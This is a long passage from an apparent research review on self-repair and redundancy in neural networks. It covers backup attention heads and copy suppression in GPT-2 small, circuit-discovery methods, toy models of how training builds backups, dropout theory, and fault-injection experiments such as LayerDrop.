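Head 10.6 is the same head whose contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers. They deleted three heads completely and measured the direct effect of head 10.6, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped the names in two heads and measured the effect on the final answer. The extra head that Gong and colleagues deleted can't explain the disagreement, because it is in the same layer as head 10.6. Perhaps head 10.6 responds to a missing output but not to a wrong name. If so, whether a component counts as a backup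 depends partly on the kind of failure.

The term "counterweight" can also mislead. Most of the later neurons identified in the true/false task oppose the correct verdict in the intact model, so damage to the core weakens their opposition. The backup name movers as a group support the correct name in the intact model and support it more after damage. Both patterns give a negative gain, although the first is anti-erasure and the second is closer to a true backup. A perfectly dormant backup could also obey the law. For example, with an own contribution of 0.7 and a gain of −0.7, it would contribute nothing at λ = 1 and 0.7 at λ = 0. The gain describes only how a component responds to the core, so we also need its own contribution to know whether the component is silent in the intact model.

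If q can take values between 0 and 1, the dormant backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues responds in proportion. With q = 0.5, the primary components and the backup each supply half of w. Their experiments show a similar pattern. They scaled the name movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter and measured the drop in logits from ablating a backup at each step. The average drop grew from 0.047 through 0.062, 0.076 and 0.090 to 0.104 logits, almost in a straight line. The two studies' graded measurements largely agree, although one describes dormant heads that become active and the other describes couplings that are always present.

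Both sets of curves average over many prompts, and those of Gong and colleagues also average over eight heads. The average could therefore rise smoothly even if each head switched on abruptly, but at a different level of damage for each prompt. The averages show no sign of a common threshold, but ruling out abrupt switching in individual heads would require response curves for single heads on single prompts.

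### Copy suppression as a standing coupling

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small had the strongest response in the test by Ahmad and colleagues, with a gain of −0.89, seven times the next largest. McDougall and colleagues had earlier found copy suppression in this head, and their account of it shows how a component can compensate without detecting a failure.

An attention head compares the residual stream at the current position with the residual stream at earlier positions, and copies information from the positions that match best. In head 10.7, the match depends on the word the model is about to predict, so the head finds earlier occurrences of that word. McDougall and colleagues checked both the matching and the suppression in the weights. For 96 per cent of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token matched that token better than any other. For 85 per cent, attending to a token put it among the ten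 tokens that the head suppressed most. The strength of the match varies with the model's confidence in a repeated word, on ordinary text as much as after an ablation, so the head needs no separate response to missing name movers.

Such couplings can form chains. Head 11.10 also suppresses copies, but it has less of a prediction to respond to once head 10.7 has suppressed a word. McDougall and colleagues found that ablating head 10.7 therefore often leads head 11.10 to take over some of the suppression. In the later dose experiment, head 11.10 was the one reachable head with a clearly curved response. The curve became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers. A curved dose response can thus come from an uncontrolled intermediate component and is not necessarily evidence of a switch.

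Copy suppression has a plausible use in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues measured how each head affects the confidence of GPT-2 small and found that most heads make the model more overconfident, while head 10.7 makes it less so. They also found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so it can arise without deliberately disabling parts of the network during training. It was weaker in those models, but dropout may not be the reason. Pythia also uses separate matrices to read tokens in and to score them at the output, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, and one theory is that these heads correct a copying error caused by sharing the matrix.

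Copy suppression is the clearest case of a coupling that is always active, but it doesn't explain the backup name movers, which respond to a signal that is still unidentified.

### Redundant paths that circuit discovery misses

Some redundancy requires no component to change its behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of connection. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share. Both inputs to an OR gate may be active all the time, in which case removing one changes little, even though the other neither switches on nor increases its output.

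The usual way to find circuits, called noising, tends to miss backup paths. Researchers run the model on a normal sentence, replace one connection's signal with its value on an altered sentence, and keep the connection if the answer gets worse. In an OR gate with two inputs, replacing either one alone does no harm, so a method that scores each connection separately misses both. A method that prunes connections one after another removes the first and keeps the second, which has become essential. The order of the search therefore determines which of the two equivalent paths appears in the published circuit.

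Denoising works in the other direction, starting from the altered sentence and restoring the normal signals one at a time. Restoring either input to an OR gate restores the answer, so denoising finds both inputs. It can miss AND gates because restoring a single input has no effect. Chen and colleagues use both methods and classify connections found only by denoising as OR, those found only by noising as AND, and those found by both as ADDER.

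On the name task in GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This supports the idea that the model has interchangeable paths for one job. The gate labels are approximate, however, because they depend on how many connections each method is allowed to keep, and the proportions of the three gate types varied with the discovery algorithm. The ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than either other kind, which fits the roughly proportional responses in the dose experiments.

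Redundancy of this kind also complicates comparisons between circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one simple copying task from five Pythia models. Given a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, the model had to predict D. Only the frequency of the tokens in the training data varied. The circuits contained different connections, even across repeated extractions with equally common tokens. Yet connections found with tokens of one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies, and in every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

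Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm was sampling from a set of interchangeable circuits. Their methods could detect real differences. When they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the extracted circuits differed in function as well as structure. The main result applies to connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences between features inside a component.

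If a researcher extracts one circuit from an intact model and a different one from a damaged model, they can't infer that the model switched from a primary mechanism to a reserve. Both circuits may be partial samples of a redundant mechanism that was active all along. It would help to take the circuit found in the damaged model, run it in the intact model, and measure its components there.

### Why the response does not reveal its origin

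The results of Ahmad and colleagues describe a single pass through the network. Training may still have produced the couplings, possibly for protection. If components often failed during training, a later component that compensated in proportion to the missing signal would reduce the average error. It would need no threshold and no way to recognise a failure, and a dose experiment on the trained network would show a straight line.

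A threshold would also not prove that the backup was learned as protection. Attention can shift sharply from one word to another when their match scores are close, so a head that does this on ordinary text might look like an emergency switch when a researcher deletes an earlier head. Both a threshold and a gradual response are compatible with redundancy learned in response to failures and with redundancy that arose as a by-product.

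Whether backups are silent is somewhat more informative, because training has little reason to preserve a component that does not affect the output. The known backups already add 0.57 logits on the task for which they serve as backups, so ordinary training could have maintained them without any failures. If they had been silent on all ordinary text, failures during training would have been an attractive explanation for their survival. Their contribution removes this argument for the failure-driven account but does not refute the account, since failures could have strengthened heads that were already useful.

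## What theory says gradient descent can build and keep

Gradient descent has no direct way to keep a backup that does nothing until another component fails. At each step, it changes every weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would alter the loss, the error that training minimises. If a pathway has no effect on the loss, its gradients are zero, and training on the data doesn't strengthen or correct it. Many training methods also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the fraction is one ten-thousandth, so an unused weight falls to 37 per cent of its original size after 10,000 steps and to less than 1 per cent after 50,000. Without weight decay, the pathway would keep its weights, but it may still stop working because the components that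 feed into it keep changing.

This maintenance problem applies only to pathways that are idle on all of the training data, but for those it is serious. An attention head uses the same weights on every text, so useful work on any kind of text can maintain it. A head can also remain useful after another head learns the same job, because a language model's loss falls a little whenever the correct token becomes more probable. A second head that raises the same logit therefore still gets some gradient. Work on modular addition has explored the related pressure to widen the margin between right and wrong answers.

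### Two parallel paths

Two toy models with invented numbers illustrate what failures during training can change. In the first, a network has two paths with one weight each, its output is w₁ + w₂, the target is 1, and the loss is the squared error. If nothing fails, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss, including 1 and 0. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays constant and the initial weights alone determine the final ones. For example, starting weights of 0.3 and 0.1 end up as 0.6 and 0.4.

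Now suppose that each path fails independently with probability 0.1, which sets its contribution to zero. If one path does all the work, the expected loss is 0.1. The best solution gives both paths a weight of 1/1.9, or about 0.526:

| Paths working | Probability | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 1.053 | 0.003 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.526 | 0.224 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

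The expected loss is now 0.053, roughly half of what it was. Failures have turned an arbitrary split into a definite preference for sharing.

This works only if the paths fail independently. If both always failed together, the expected loss would be at least 0.1 however the network divided the computation between them. This is a problem for natural dropout, because a single training update changes all the weights and could well damage a component and its backup together.

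The model is fault-tolerant but has no self-repair. When one path fails, the other contributes the same amount as before, so the output falls by the full direct effect of the lost path. Training with failures can therefore produce redundancy that the usual measure of self-repair does not detect.

Equal weights also don't prove that there were failures, because weight decay can produce them too. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. If each path is a single weight and the paths must add up to 1, the penalty is 1 for one path and 0.5 for an equal split between two. The result changes with depth. If each path is a product of L weights, the smallest penalty for contributing w is L × w^(2/L). With two layers, the total penalty is the same for one path and two. With three, it is 3 for one path and 3.78 for an equal split, so weight decay pushes towards a single path.

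### A gated backup

Self-repair needs a later component that responds to an earlier one. The second toy model has one:

y = x + g(1 − x)

Here x is the output of the primary component, which is normally 1, and g is the strength of the backup. The target is 1. While x is 1, the backup adds nothing. When the primary fails, x is 0 and the output is g. If failures occur with probability p and weight decay has strength d, training minimises

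½p(1 − g)² + ½dg²

The first term pulls g towards 1 and the second pulls it towards 0. They balance at

g = p/(p + d)

With d = 0.01, the backup reaches a strength of 0.91 if the primary fails one time in ten, 0.5 if it fails one time in a hundred, and 0.09 if it fails one time in a thousand. If the primary never fails, the best strength is zero. The backup's strength depends on how often failures occur relative to the weight decay, much as the adaptive explanation of genetic robustness depends on the mutation rate. Without weight decay, even rare failures would eventually bring g to 1, and with no failures g would stay at its initial value.

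But in this model a "failure" is any case in which x is 0 and the target is 1, so an input on which a healthy primary outputs 0 affects g in the same way as a broken primary. If the name movers missed one name in a hundred because of how the sentence was phrased, a backup would get the same support as if they broke down on one sentence in a hundred. The final weights would be identical, even though the first case is by-product redundancy and the second is failure-driven.

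The backup can develop even if the primary never goes silent. If x varies, the average of (1 − x)² replaces p in the formula. A primary that is always off by 0.1, in one direction or the other, gives an average of 0.01, so the backup again reaches a strength of 0.5 when d = 0.01. A later component that learned to correct small errors would then also compensate for a complete deletion. This may be one reason why proportional responses like those measured by Ahmad and colleagues are common.

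The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. This doesn't help a pathway whose gradient is always zero, but it amplifies rare gradients. If failures occur in a share p of the steps, the average gradient is proportional to p and its typical size (the root mean square) to √p, so the update to the backup is proportional to √p. AdamW, a common variant, applies weight decay separately, without this division. In the toy model, the backup then grows to nearly full strength if √p is larger than d. With p = 0.001 and d = 0.01, g approaches 1, compared with 0.09 under plain gradient descent. This rough estimate assumes that Adam's running averages cover several failures. If weight decay is instead part of the loss, Adam rescales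 the decay and the gradient from failures alike, and g stays at about p/(p + d).

Unlike the damage from ordinary dropout, the damage in natural dropout lasts until training repairs it. Suppose x is a trainable weight and a bad update sets it to 0 while g is also 0. The formula is symmetric in x and g, so gradient descent raises both at the same rate. By the time the squared error has fallen to 0.01, each is about 0.68. A single breakdown can therefore create a second pathway, but keeping it is harder. With a weight decay of 0.01 on both weights, the equal arrangement is unstable, and any small difference grows until one path produces nearly all of the output. Both paths would last only if breakdowns recurred before the weaker one had decayed.

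### Competition between deeper paths

Paths with several layers compete more strongly than paths with a single weight. If every layer of a path has weight a, an L-layer path contributes a^L, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to a^(L−1), the product of the other weights. If two three-layer paths have weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the first path's weights grow four times as fast. The first path may then supply the whole answer while the second is still close to zero, which leaves no error for the second to learn from.

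Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, derived this winner-takes-all outcome for linear networks trained in very small steps. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes the same process as a race. A network specialises completely if one path finishes learning before the other begins, and the initial weights decide whether this happens. Shared structure can also decide the race. In *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), the pathways that share the most structure across tasks learn fastest and come to dominate the solution. On this theory, heads with many uses should crowd out spare copies.

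Temporary damage can change which path learns a feature without producing a backup. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) studied networks with two paths and impaired one of them for part of training. An early impairment led the other path to learn more of the feature, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks. A late impairment had almost no effect on how the paths finally divided the work. For natural dropout, this suggests that an early breakdown might transfer a job to another component instead of leaving two components that can do it, and that a late one might change little. However, the paths were impaired for only a single period, and repeated brief failures may act differently.

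The winner-takes-all result depends on small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that solutions with a single path are sharp, meaning that the loss curves steeply around them. Formally, sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle where the sharpness is above 2/η, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. For paths of L layers whose weights are balanced across the layers,

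sharpness = L × sum over paths of (contribution)^(2 − 2/L)

For L greater than 2, the sharpness is lowest when all paths contribute equally. Using H equally contributing paths instead of one multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L − 1).

With a target of 1 and two four-layer paths, the sharpness is 4 if one path carries the whole signal and 2.83 if they share it equally. A step size above 0.5 therefore makes the single-path solution unstable, while the equal split remains stable up to 0.71. At a step size of 0.6, the sharpness has to fall to 3.33, which corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16. In Kim and Lee's simulations, one path first dominates, as it does with small steps. The loss then oscillates, which moves part of the signal to the other paths until the solution is flat enough to be stable. The same happened in a small nonlinear network with two paths. It also happened between linear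 paths of different depths, although the shallower path learns faster at first.

This process spreads only the stronger features, because weak ones are not sharp enough to become unstable. If the step is too large, the dominant path can overshoot zero and the rebalancing fails. The proofs cover plain gradient descent on linear networks, so they may not apply to transformers trained with Adam.

No component fails in this theory, so the redundancy is a by-product of the step size. Experiments that compare training with and without failures would therefore have to use the same step size in both. As in the first toy model, the balanced paths each supply part of the output, but neither contributes more when the other is removed.

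### Theorems about dropout

For simple networks, researchers have worked out exactly what dropout favours. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed linear networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit stays active with probability θ, and the active units are scaled up by 1/θ to keep the average output the same. Averaged over the random deletions, the loss is

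ordinary loss + ((1 − θ)/θ) × sum over units of (incoming norm)² × (outgoing norm)²

where the norm is the length of a unit's vector of weights. The extra term is small when many units each contribute a little and large when a few contribute a lot. At the best solution, the product of the two norms is the same for every hidden unit. For autoencoders (networks that reproduce their input) with the same weights in both layers, this holds at every local minimum, no matter how low the dropout rate is.

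The first toy model is a special case. With θ = 0.9, the formula gives each path a weight of 0.474 before scaling up and 0.526 after, with an expected loss of 0.053.

Equal norms do not always mean redundancy. If two hidden units have to carry two equally strong features, each unit could carry one feature or both could carry a mixture. The norms are equal either way, and dropout favours neither arrangement. Real duplication requires more units than features, or features that the network can do without. Mianjy and colleagues also proved that dropout favours low-rank solutions, which carry fewer independent features. Suppose a network has two units and two features, one of strength 1 and the other of strength 0.04. Without dropout, it learns both. With a 10 per cent dropout rate, the best solution omits the weak feature and uses both units for the strong one. This protects the strong feature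 with capacity that could have carried the weak one.

The pressure towards duplication is stronger in nonlinear networks. In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) showed that applying dropout to the last hidden layer of a network with squared loss adds a penalty on the square of each unit's contribution, summed over all training examples. If ten units must together produce an output of 1, the sum of squares is 1 when one unit produces all of it and 0.1 when all ten contribute equally. Because the penalty applies to each example separately, it favours units that respond alike across the whole dataset. Zhang and Xu call the resulting alignment of the units' input weights condensation. A condensed network computes the same function as a narrower one, so several of its units are copies in a fairly literal sense.

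Zhang and Xu also trained networks with the penalty but without dropout. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, these networks reached about the same test accuracy as networks trained with dropout, over 88 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a network with neither. The extra penalty term was also almost the same size in both. By definition, only the networks trained with dropout can have failure-driven redundancy, but both training methods push towards the same solutions, so this pressure can also arise without failures.

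Units trained with dropout can learn the same signal but have different noise. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives equations for a two-layer "student" network that learns from the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. With two student units and one teacher unit, both student units learn the teacher's signal plus some noise. Without dropout, they train on the same examples at the same time and pick up similar noise. Dropout makes the noise more independent, so more of it cancels when the network adds the units' outputs. This reduces the error even though each unit matches the teacher less closely. Such a pair is a better backup than two exact copies, which would have the same errors.

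With several teacher units, each student unit normally specialises to match one of them. Mori and Mignacco found that strong enough dropout prevents this. Each student unit then continues to overlap equally with all the teacher units, so losing one student unit would weaken every feature a little without removing any. Their derivation assumes equal numbers of student and teacher units and a small learning rate.

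The networks in all three papers add up the contributions of their hidden units directly, so in the theorems no later layer can respond to a missing unit, and there is no self-repair. The results explain how dropout spreads work across components but not how it might produce a head that becomes more active when another is removed. The gated model, though only a toy, is a better guide to how that could happen.

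### Flat minima

A more general argument for redundancy is that ordinary training, even without dropout, favours solutions that tolerate disturbance. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly increase the loss. Finite steps and the noise from small batches tend to drive training out of sharp minima, as in the work of Kim and Lee. Zhang and Xu cite a result that gradient descent with learning rate ε behaves approximately as if it also minimised ε/4 times the squared size of the gradient. Unlike the dropout penalty, this pressure vanishes as the steps become smaller.

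Zhang and Xu found that dropout leads to flatter minima, so training a network to tolerate deletions can also make it tolerate small weight changes. The argument for redundancy in ordinary models depends on the reverse, but a network that tolerates small weight changes does not necessarily tolerate losing a whole component.

In the first toy model without failures, all solutions are equally flat. The curvature of the loss (1 − w₁ − w₂)² is the same at weights of 1 and 0 as at 0.5 and 0.5. But deleting the w₁ path raises the loss by 1 in the first case and by 0.25 in the second. Flatness doesn't predict this difference because it describes the loss only near the trained weights, and a deletion moves a weight all the way to zero.

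Rescaling weights can also change flatness without changing the effect of a deletion. Suppose a path consists of two weights, a and b, with output ab and loss (1 − ab)². The weights 1 and 1 give the same output as 10 and 0.1, and deleting the path raises the loss from 0 to 1 in either case. Yet the sharpness is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. Mianjy and colleagues point out that this sort of rescaling does not affect the dropout objective, which makes the objective a better guide to deletion than sharpness.

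The gated backup illustrates an important exception. If the primary's output is slightly wrong, the error in y is (1 − g)(1 − x). A stronger backup therefore makes the loss flatter with respect to the primary's weights, and at g = 1 errors in the primary no longer affect y. The same backup also compensates fully when the primary is deleted. Small disturbances can thus produce tolerance to large ones, but only because this backup responds in proportion to the primary's error. A backup that stayed off until x fell below 0.5 would not react to small errors, so pressure toward flatness would not lead training to build it.

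The couplings that Ahmad and colleagues measured also respond roughly in proportion, so a preference for flat minima could in principle have strengthened them. We don't know whether it did, because a component that corrects ordinary errors would respond the same way.

### Error-correcting programs and Bayesian learning

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes the flatness argument more precise by measuring how much of the parameter space around a solution fits almost as well as the solution itself. The volume in which the loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A Bayesian learner assigns probability to all parameters that fit the data. As the data accumulate, it puts more of that probability near solutions with a low λ, among those that fit equally well, because more good parameters lie near them.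 Unlike sharpness, λ stays the same when the weights are rescaled.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, applied this theory to computer programs. They consider a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads another machine's instructions from a tape and carries them out. Each entry on the tape has some probability of being misread, separately each time the machine uses it. These probabilities are the parameters, so the correct program is the point at which all of them are zero. If the program still gives the right output after any C misreadings of the permitted kinds, then

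λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1))

where d is the number of possible errors (each wrong value that an entry could take counts separately). The reason is that such a program fails only if at least C + 1 errors coincide. With small error probabilities of size w, this has a probability of about w^(C+1), and the loss grows roughly as its square. The more errors a program corrects, the flatter the loss is around it.

A low learning coefficient need not come from backups. Murfet and Troiani work through a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. On six short inputs, 24 of its 30 possible errors never change the output when they occur alone. For those 24, the bound is 6, compared with 12 if the machine corrected nothing. Many of these errors are harmless because the machine never reaches the affected instructions or because their results no longer matter, which is closer to spare capacity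 than to a second way to check the string. For example, one error affects what the machine writes after it has already accepted the string.

Redundancy also brings new ways to go wrong with every extra copy. The table illustrates this by giving the share of the parameter space in which the program goes wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, assuming that each copy of an instruction has an error probability between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely beforehand, and that the mechanism for combining the copies never fails.

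| Design | Share of parameter space | Bound on λ |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, any spare entries unused | 1% | 1/2 |
| Two copies, either one sufficient | 5.6% | 1/2 |
| Three copies, majority vote | 0.2% | 3/4 |

A Bayesian learner would slightly favour the pair over the single copy, and the single copy over the majority vote. The pair works only if the program can detect which copy has failed, which is easy if a failed copy produces no output but difficult if it gives a wrong answer. Singular learning theory therefore doesn't predict a general preference for redundancy, and whether it predicts a preference for a particular backup depends on the design and the kind of failure.

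Murfet and Troiani limit their claim in a similar way. Their bound applies only when a chosen set of errors can occur, and it does not cover the case where every entry can fail. For example, no later step can correct an error in the final step. They also note that majority voting may help if the voting mechanism is protected, but that errors in the mechanism are a further problem.

A larger difficulty is applying the result to neural networks. In the noisy programs, a small change to a parameter makes an entry occasionally completely wrong, so tolerating small parameter changes means tolerating the rare loss of a whole part. In a neural network, a small change to a weight makes a component slightly wrong all the time, and a solution can tolerate this without surviving the component's removal. Dropout restores the link between the two kinds of tolerance because its rate is the probability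 that a component fails completely, but the experimenter sets that rate and the network doesn't learn it. Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian learning. Murfet and Troiani present the extension of their ideas to neural networks as a hypothesis.

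## Networks trained with deliberate failures

In the gated toy model, training strengthens a backup if its partner fails often enough. Researchers can test this on real networks by switching parts off during training. These experiments are positive controls, which apply a suspected cause at a known strength to see whether the effect follows. If even deliberate failures produced no redundancy, accidental failures would be unlikely to explain it.

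### Fault injection in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, engineers were building neural networks into hardware, where a unit or connection can break. Many assumed the networks would keep working, because brains survive the loss of neurons. *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks* (Segee, 1992) calls this assumption "simply not true". Segee trained networks to approximate mathematical functions and found that losing a single parameter could ruin the approximation in a multilayer perceptron, the standard design with layers of connected units.

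Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, examined a network with two hidden units that detects whether six inputs form a symmetrical pattern. The failure of one unit was catastrophic, even in larger networks trained on the same task in the usual way. They describe the redundancy left by ordinary training as haphazard. We can't infer much about language models from such tiny networks, but they show that spare units and gradient training do not guarantee fault tolerance.

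Segee and Carter (1994), in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, tried to produce fault tolerance by causing random, intermittent faults during training. The faults probably need to be intermittent. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that training after a fault continues until the working parts compensate for the broken one. If the broken part never recovers, the working parts only replace it, and the network still has no backup.

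Fault training dramatically improved the fault tolerance of radial basis function networks, in which each hidden unit responds only to inputs near its own center. In the experiments Segee reports, such a network could lose any single weight after fault training and perform as well as before or better. Segee and Carter found only a marginal improvement for multilayer perceptrons. A hidden unit in a perceptron responds to everything on one side of a boundary, so losing it can disturb the output almost everywhere.

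Segee explains the difference between the designs in terms of frequencies. If the hidden units' responses vary much faster or slower than the function they approximate, learning is difficult and the solution is very sensitive to the loss of a parameter. One possible reason is that large contributions then have to cancel almost exactly. For example, if one unit adds 50 and another subtracts 49 to give an output of 1, losing the first changes the output to −49 and losing the second changes it to 50.

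The same faults during training can produce a lot of redundancy in one network design and very little in another, so the amount of redundancy in a network is a poor guide to how often its parts failed during training. The initial weights and the training algorithm also affected fault tolerance in these studies, so comparing one network trained with faults to one trained without them could easily mislead.

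Mehrotra and colleagues also made networks more fault-tolerant without causing faults during training, by changing the learning rule to penalise large weights. They intended the change to protect against faults, but because none occurred during training, the resulting redundancy was not failure-driven in the sense used here.

Redundancy may also help a network learn. In *Training redundant artificial neural networks*, Medler and Dawson (1994) built redundancy into the design by connecting five copies of a small network to a common output unit. They gave each copy different random starting weights and trained the copies together without faults. The task was to tell whether an odd number of inputs was active. With seven inputs and standard units, all ten redundant networks learned the task within 30,000 passes through the data, and none of the ten ordinary networks did. However, the redundant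 networks had five times as many hidden units and an extra layer, so the comparison favours them.

Medler and Dawson analysed a redundant network that had learned the three-input task without deliberate failures. Its five copies could have served as replacements for one another, but they had learned different parts of the task. One copy classified most patterns correctly, and another covered the patterns that the first got wrong. A third had learned the opposite answer, which the output unit weighted negatively. Medler and Dawson expected redundant networks to resist damage better than ordinary ones, but left this for future research.

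### Dropout in logic-gate networks

Dropout is also a form of fault injection, although developers mainly use it to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) examines how dropout affects the information inside small trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. One task, COPY, was to reproduce the first of two inputs. The other, XOR, was to report whether the two inputs differed. The dropout rates were 0, 10, 30 and 50 per cent.

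They divided the information that a pair of neurons carries about the next layer into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either neuron separately, and synergistic information is available only from both together. If two neurons each hold a copy of the same random bit, they carry one redundant bit about it. If each holds an independent random bit and the target is whether the two bits differ, neither neuron alone gives any information about the target, but the pair carries one synergistic bit about it.

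Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both the COPY and XOR tasks, and it changed how well the trained networks survived permanent deletions. Proca and colleagues removed neurons one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone. XOR networks trained with dropout were still fragile, and their performance quickly collapsed when the most synergistic neurons were removed first.

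A computation is harder to protect against failures when it depends on several neurons working together. Suppose that each of ten neurons carries the answer by itself. At a dropout rate of 50 per cent, at least one of them survives in 99.9 per cent of passes (1 − 0.5¹⁰). Now suppose that the ten neurons instead form five pairs, and that a pair works only if both members survive. Also at 50 per cent dropout, at least one pair survives in only 76 per cent of passes (1 − 0.75⁵).

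Failures during training should therefore produce backups more readily for simple jobs than for jobs that need several parts. Iterative inference leads to a similar expectation, since Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs are too complex for several heads to each do. Finding backups mainly for simple jobs would not distinguish between the two explanations.

Proca and colleagues measured information that neurons carry at the same time in the intact network. A backup neuron whose activity stayed constant until another neuron failed would carry no information before the failure, so it would not count as redundant. The experiment is good evidence that dropout makes neurons share information, but it was not designed to show whether dropout makes any of them respond when another fails.

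### Removable parts in transformers

*Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (Wang and Tu, 2020) describes a similar experiment on a larger scale. Wang and Tu trained models to translate from English to German with dropout rates of 0, 10, 30 and 50 per cent. They then zeroed the output of each attention or MLP sub-layer in turn and measured the drop in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. In general, models trained with lower dropout rates could lose fewer sub-layers without harm.

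Differences in model quality probably do not explain this result. The models trained without dropout and with 50 per cent dropout had almost the same BLEU scores, 25.58 and 25.72, although both scored lower than the models trained with dropout rates in between. But some parts may be removable because they do nothing useful, rather than because other parts can replace them. Wang and Tu also found fewer removable parts in models trained on more data, presumably because there was more to learn. Dropout might have the opposite effect by preventing the model from learning finer patterns, leaving some parts contributing little.

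However, the removable parts were not all idle. In models trained with 10 per cent dropout, Wang and Tu could remove three or four sub-layers together without loss, but removing more did considerable harm. Yet the task did not require all the parts that the trained model had come to depend on. A new English–German model built without seven of the least important sub-layers reached a BLEU score of 27.60, compared with 27.56 for the full model.

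Ordinary dropout deletes single units, whereas most studies of self-repair delete whole heads or layers. A few training methods also delete these larger parts. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) dropped whole attention heads while training a translation model, which raised its BLEU score from 28.7 to 29.4. Ordinary dropout in the attention layers left the score at 28.7. The size of the deleted part evidently can matter, although the comparison measured translation quality, not redundancy.

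*Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (2020) reports that randomly removing heads during the training of speech recognition models forced heads that were redundant in the ordinary models to learn useful patterns. Such training can reduce redundancy if a redundant head is defined as an idle one, but can increase it if a redundant head is defined as one whose function another head can perform.

LayerDrop causes even larger failures by skipping whole layers during training. Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) introduced it in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* as a way to shorten a trained model without retraining it. They trained a 16-layer language model in which each layer had a 20 per cent chance of being skipped on any pass, then removed every other layer. The resulting eight-layer model had a perplexity of 20.78 on held-out text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally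 likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training the shortened model again only lowered its perplexity to 20.56. The same kind of cut badly damaged models trained without LayerDrop.

This tolerance went well beyond the usual failures in training, where an average of 12.8 of the 16 layers were active and eight or more were missing in only about 0.7 per cent of passes. LayerDrop also did not harm the complete model, which had a perplexity of 18.3 on a separate test set, compared with 18.7 for the same design without LayerDrop. A network can therefore become more fault-tolerant without becoming worse at its task, at least on a dataset small enough for overfitting to be a problem.

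But the model did not learn to tolerate all removals equally well. Removing eight consecutive layers was harmful, especially when they were the first or last half of the model. LayerDrop skips layers independently and at the same rate, so any set of eight layers was as likely to be missing during training as any other, and the difference must come from what the layers do. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model without its first half cannot process the input properly, and that one without its last half cannot turn its results into predictions. Wang and Tu also found that some sub-layers remained much more important than others after training with LayerDrop. Repeated failures during training encourage redundancy, but they don't ensure that other parts of the network can learn to do what the missing part did.

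### Sharing a load and replacing a part

Most of these experiments measure how well a network performs with parts missing. As in the toy models, a network can still perform well either because several components share the work or because one contributes more when another fails. The table compares these two designs using invented numbers. In the shared design, four components each add 0.25 to the answer's logit. In the backup design, component A adds 1.0, and component B adds 0.75 if A is missing and nothing otherwise.

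| | Shared load | Primary and backup |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of A | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Loss when A is removed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Self-repair after removing A | 0 | 0.75 |
| Loss when B is removed | 0.25 | 0 |
| Loss when A and B are removed | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing A causes the same loss in both designs, so measuring only that loss cannot distinguish them. Researchers would also have to measure A's direct effect, or remove A and B both separately and together. The joint loss equals the sum of the separate losses in the shared design and is four times that sum in the backup design.

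Gong and colleagues report a joint effect of this kind in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This fits the measurements showing that backup heads contributed more after the name movers were removed. But the result comes from a single model and doesn't show whether dropout increased the effect.

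Wang and Tu's joint removals look similar, since sub-layers that were harmless to remove one at a time were harmful to remove together. But translation quality is a less suitable measure than logits, because a model can lose some support for a word and still choose it. Suppose the shared design in the table gives the right answer whenever the total is above 0.6. Removing one component leaves 0.75, so the answer stays right, while removing two leaves 0.5, so the answer becomes wrong. A shared design can therefore look like a backup when researchers measure only the final answer.

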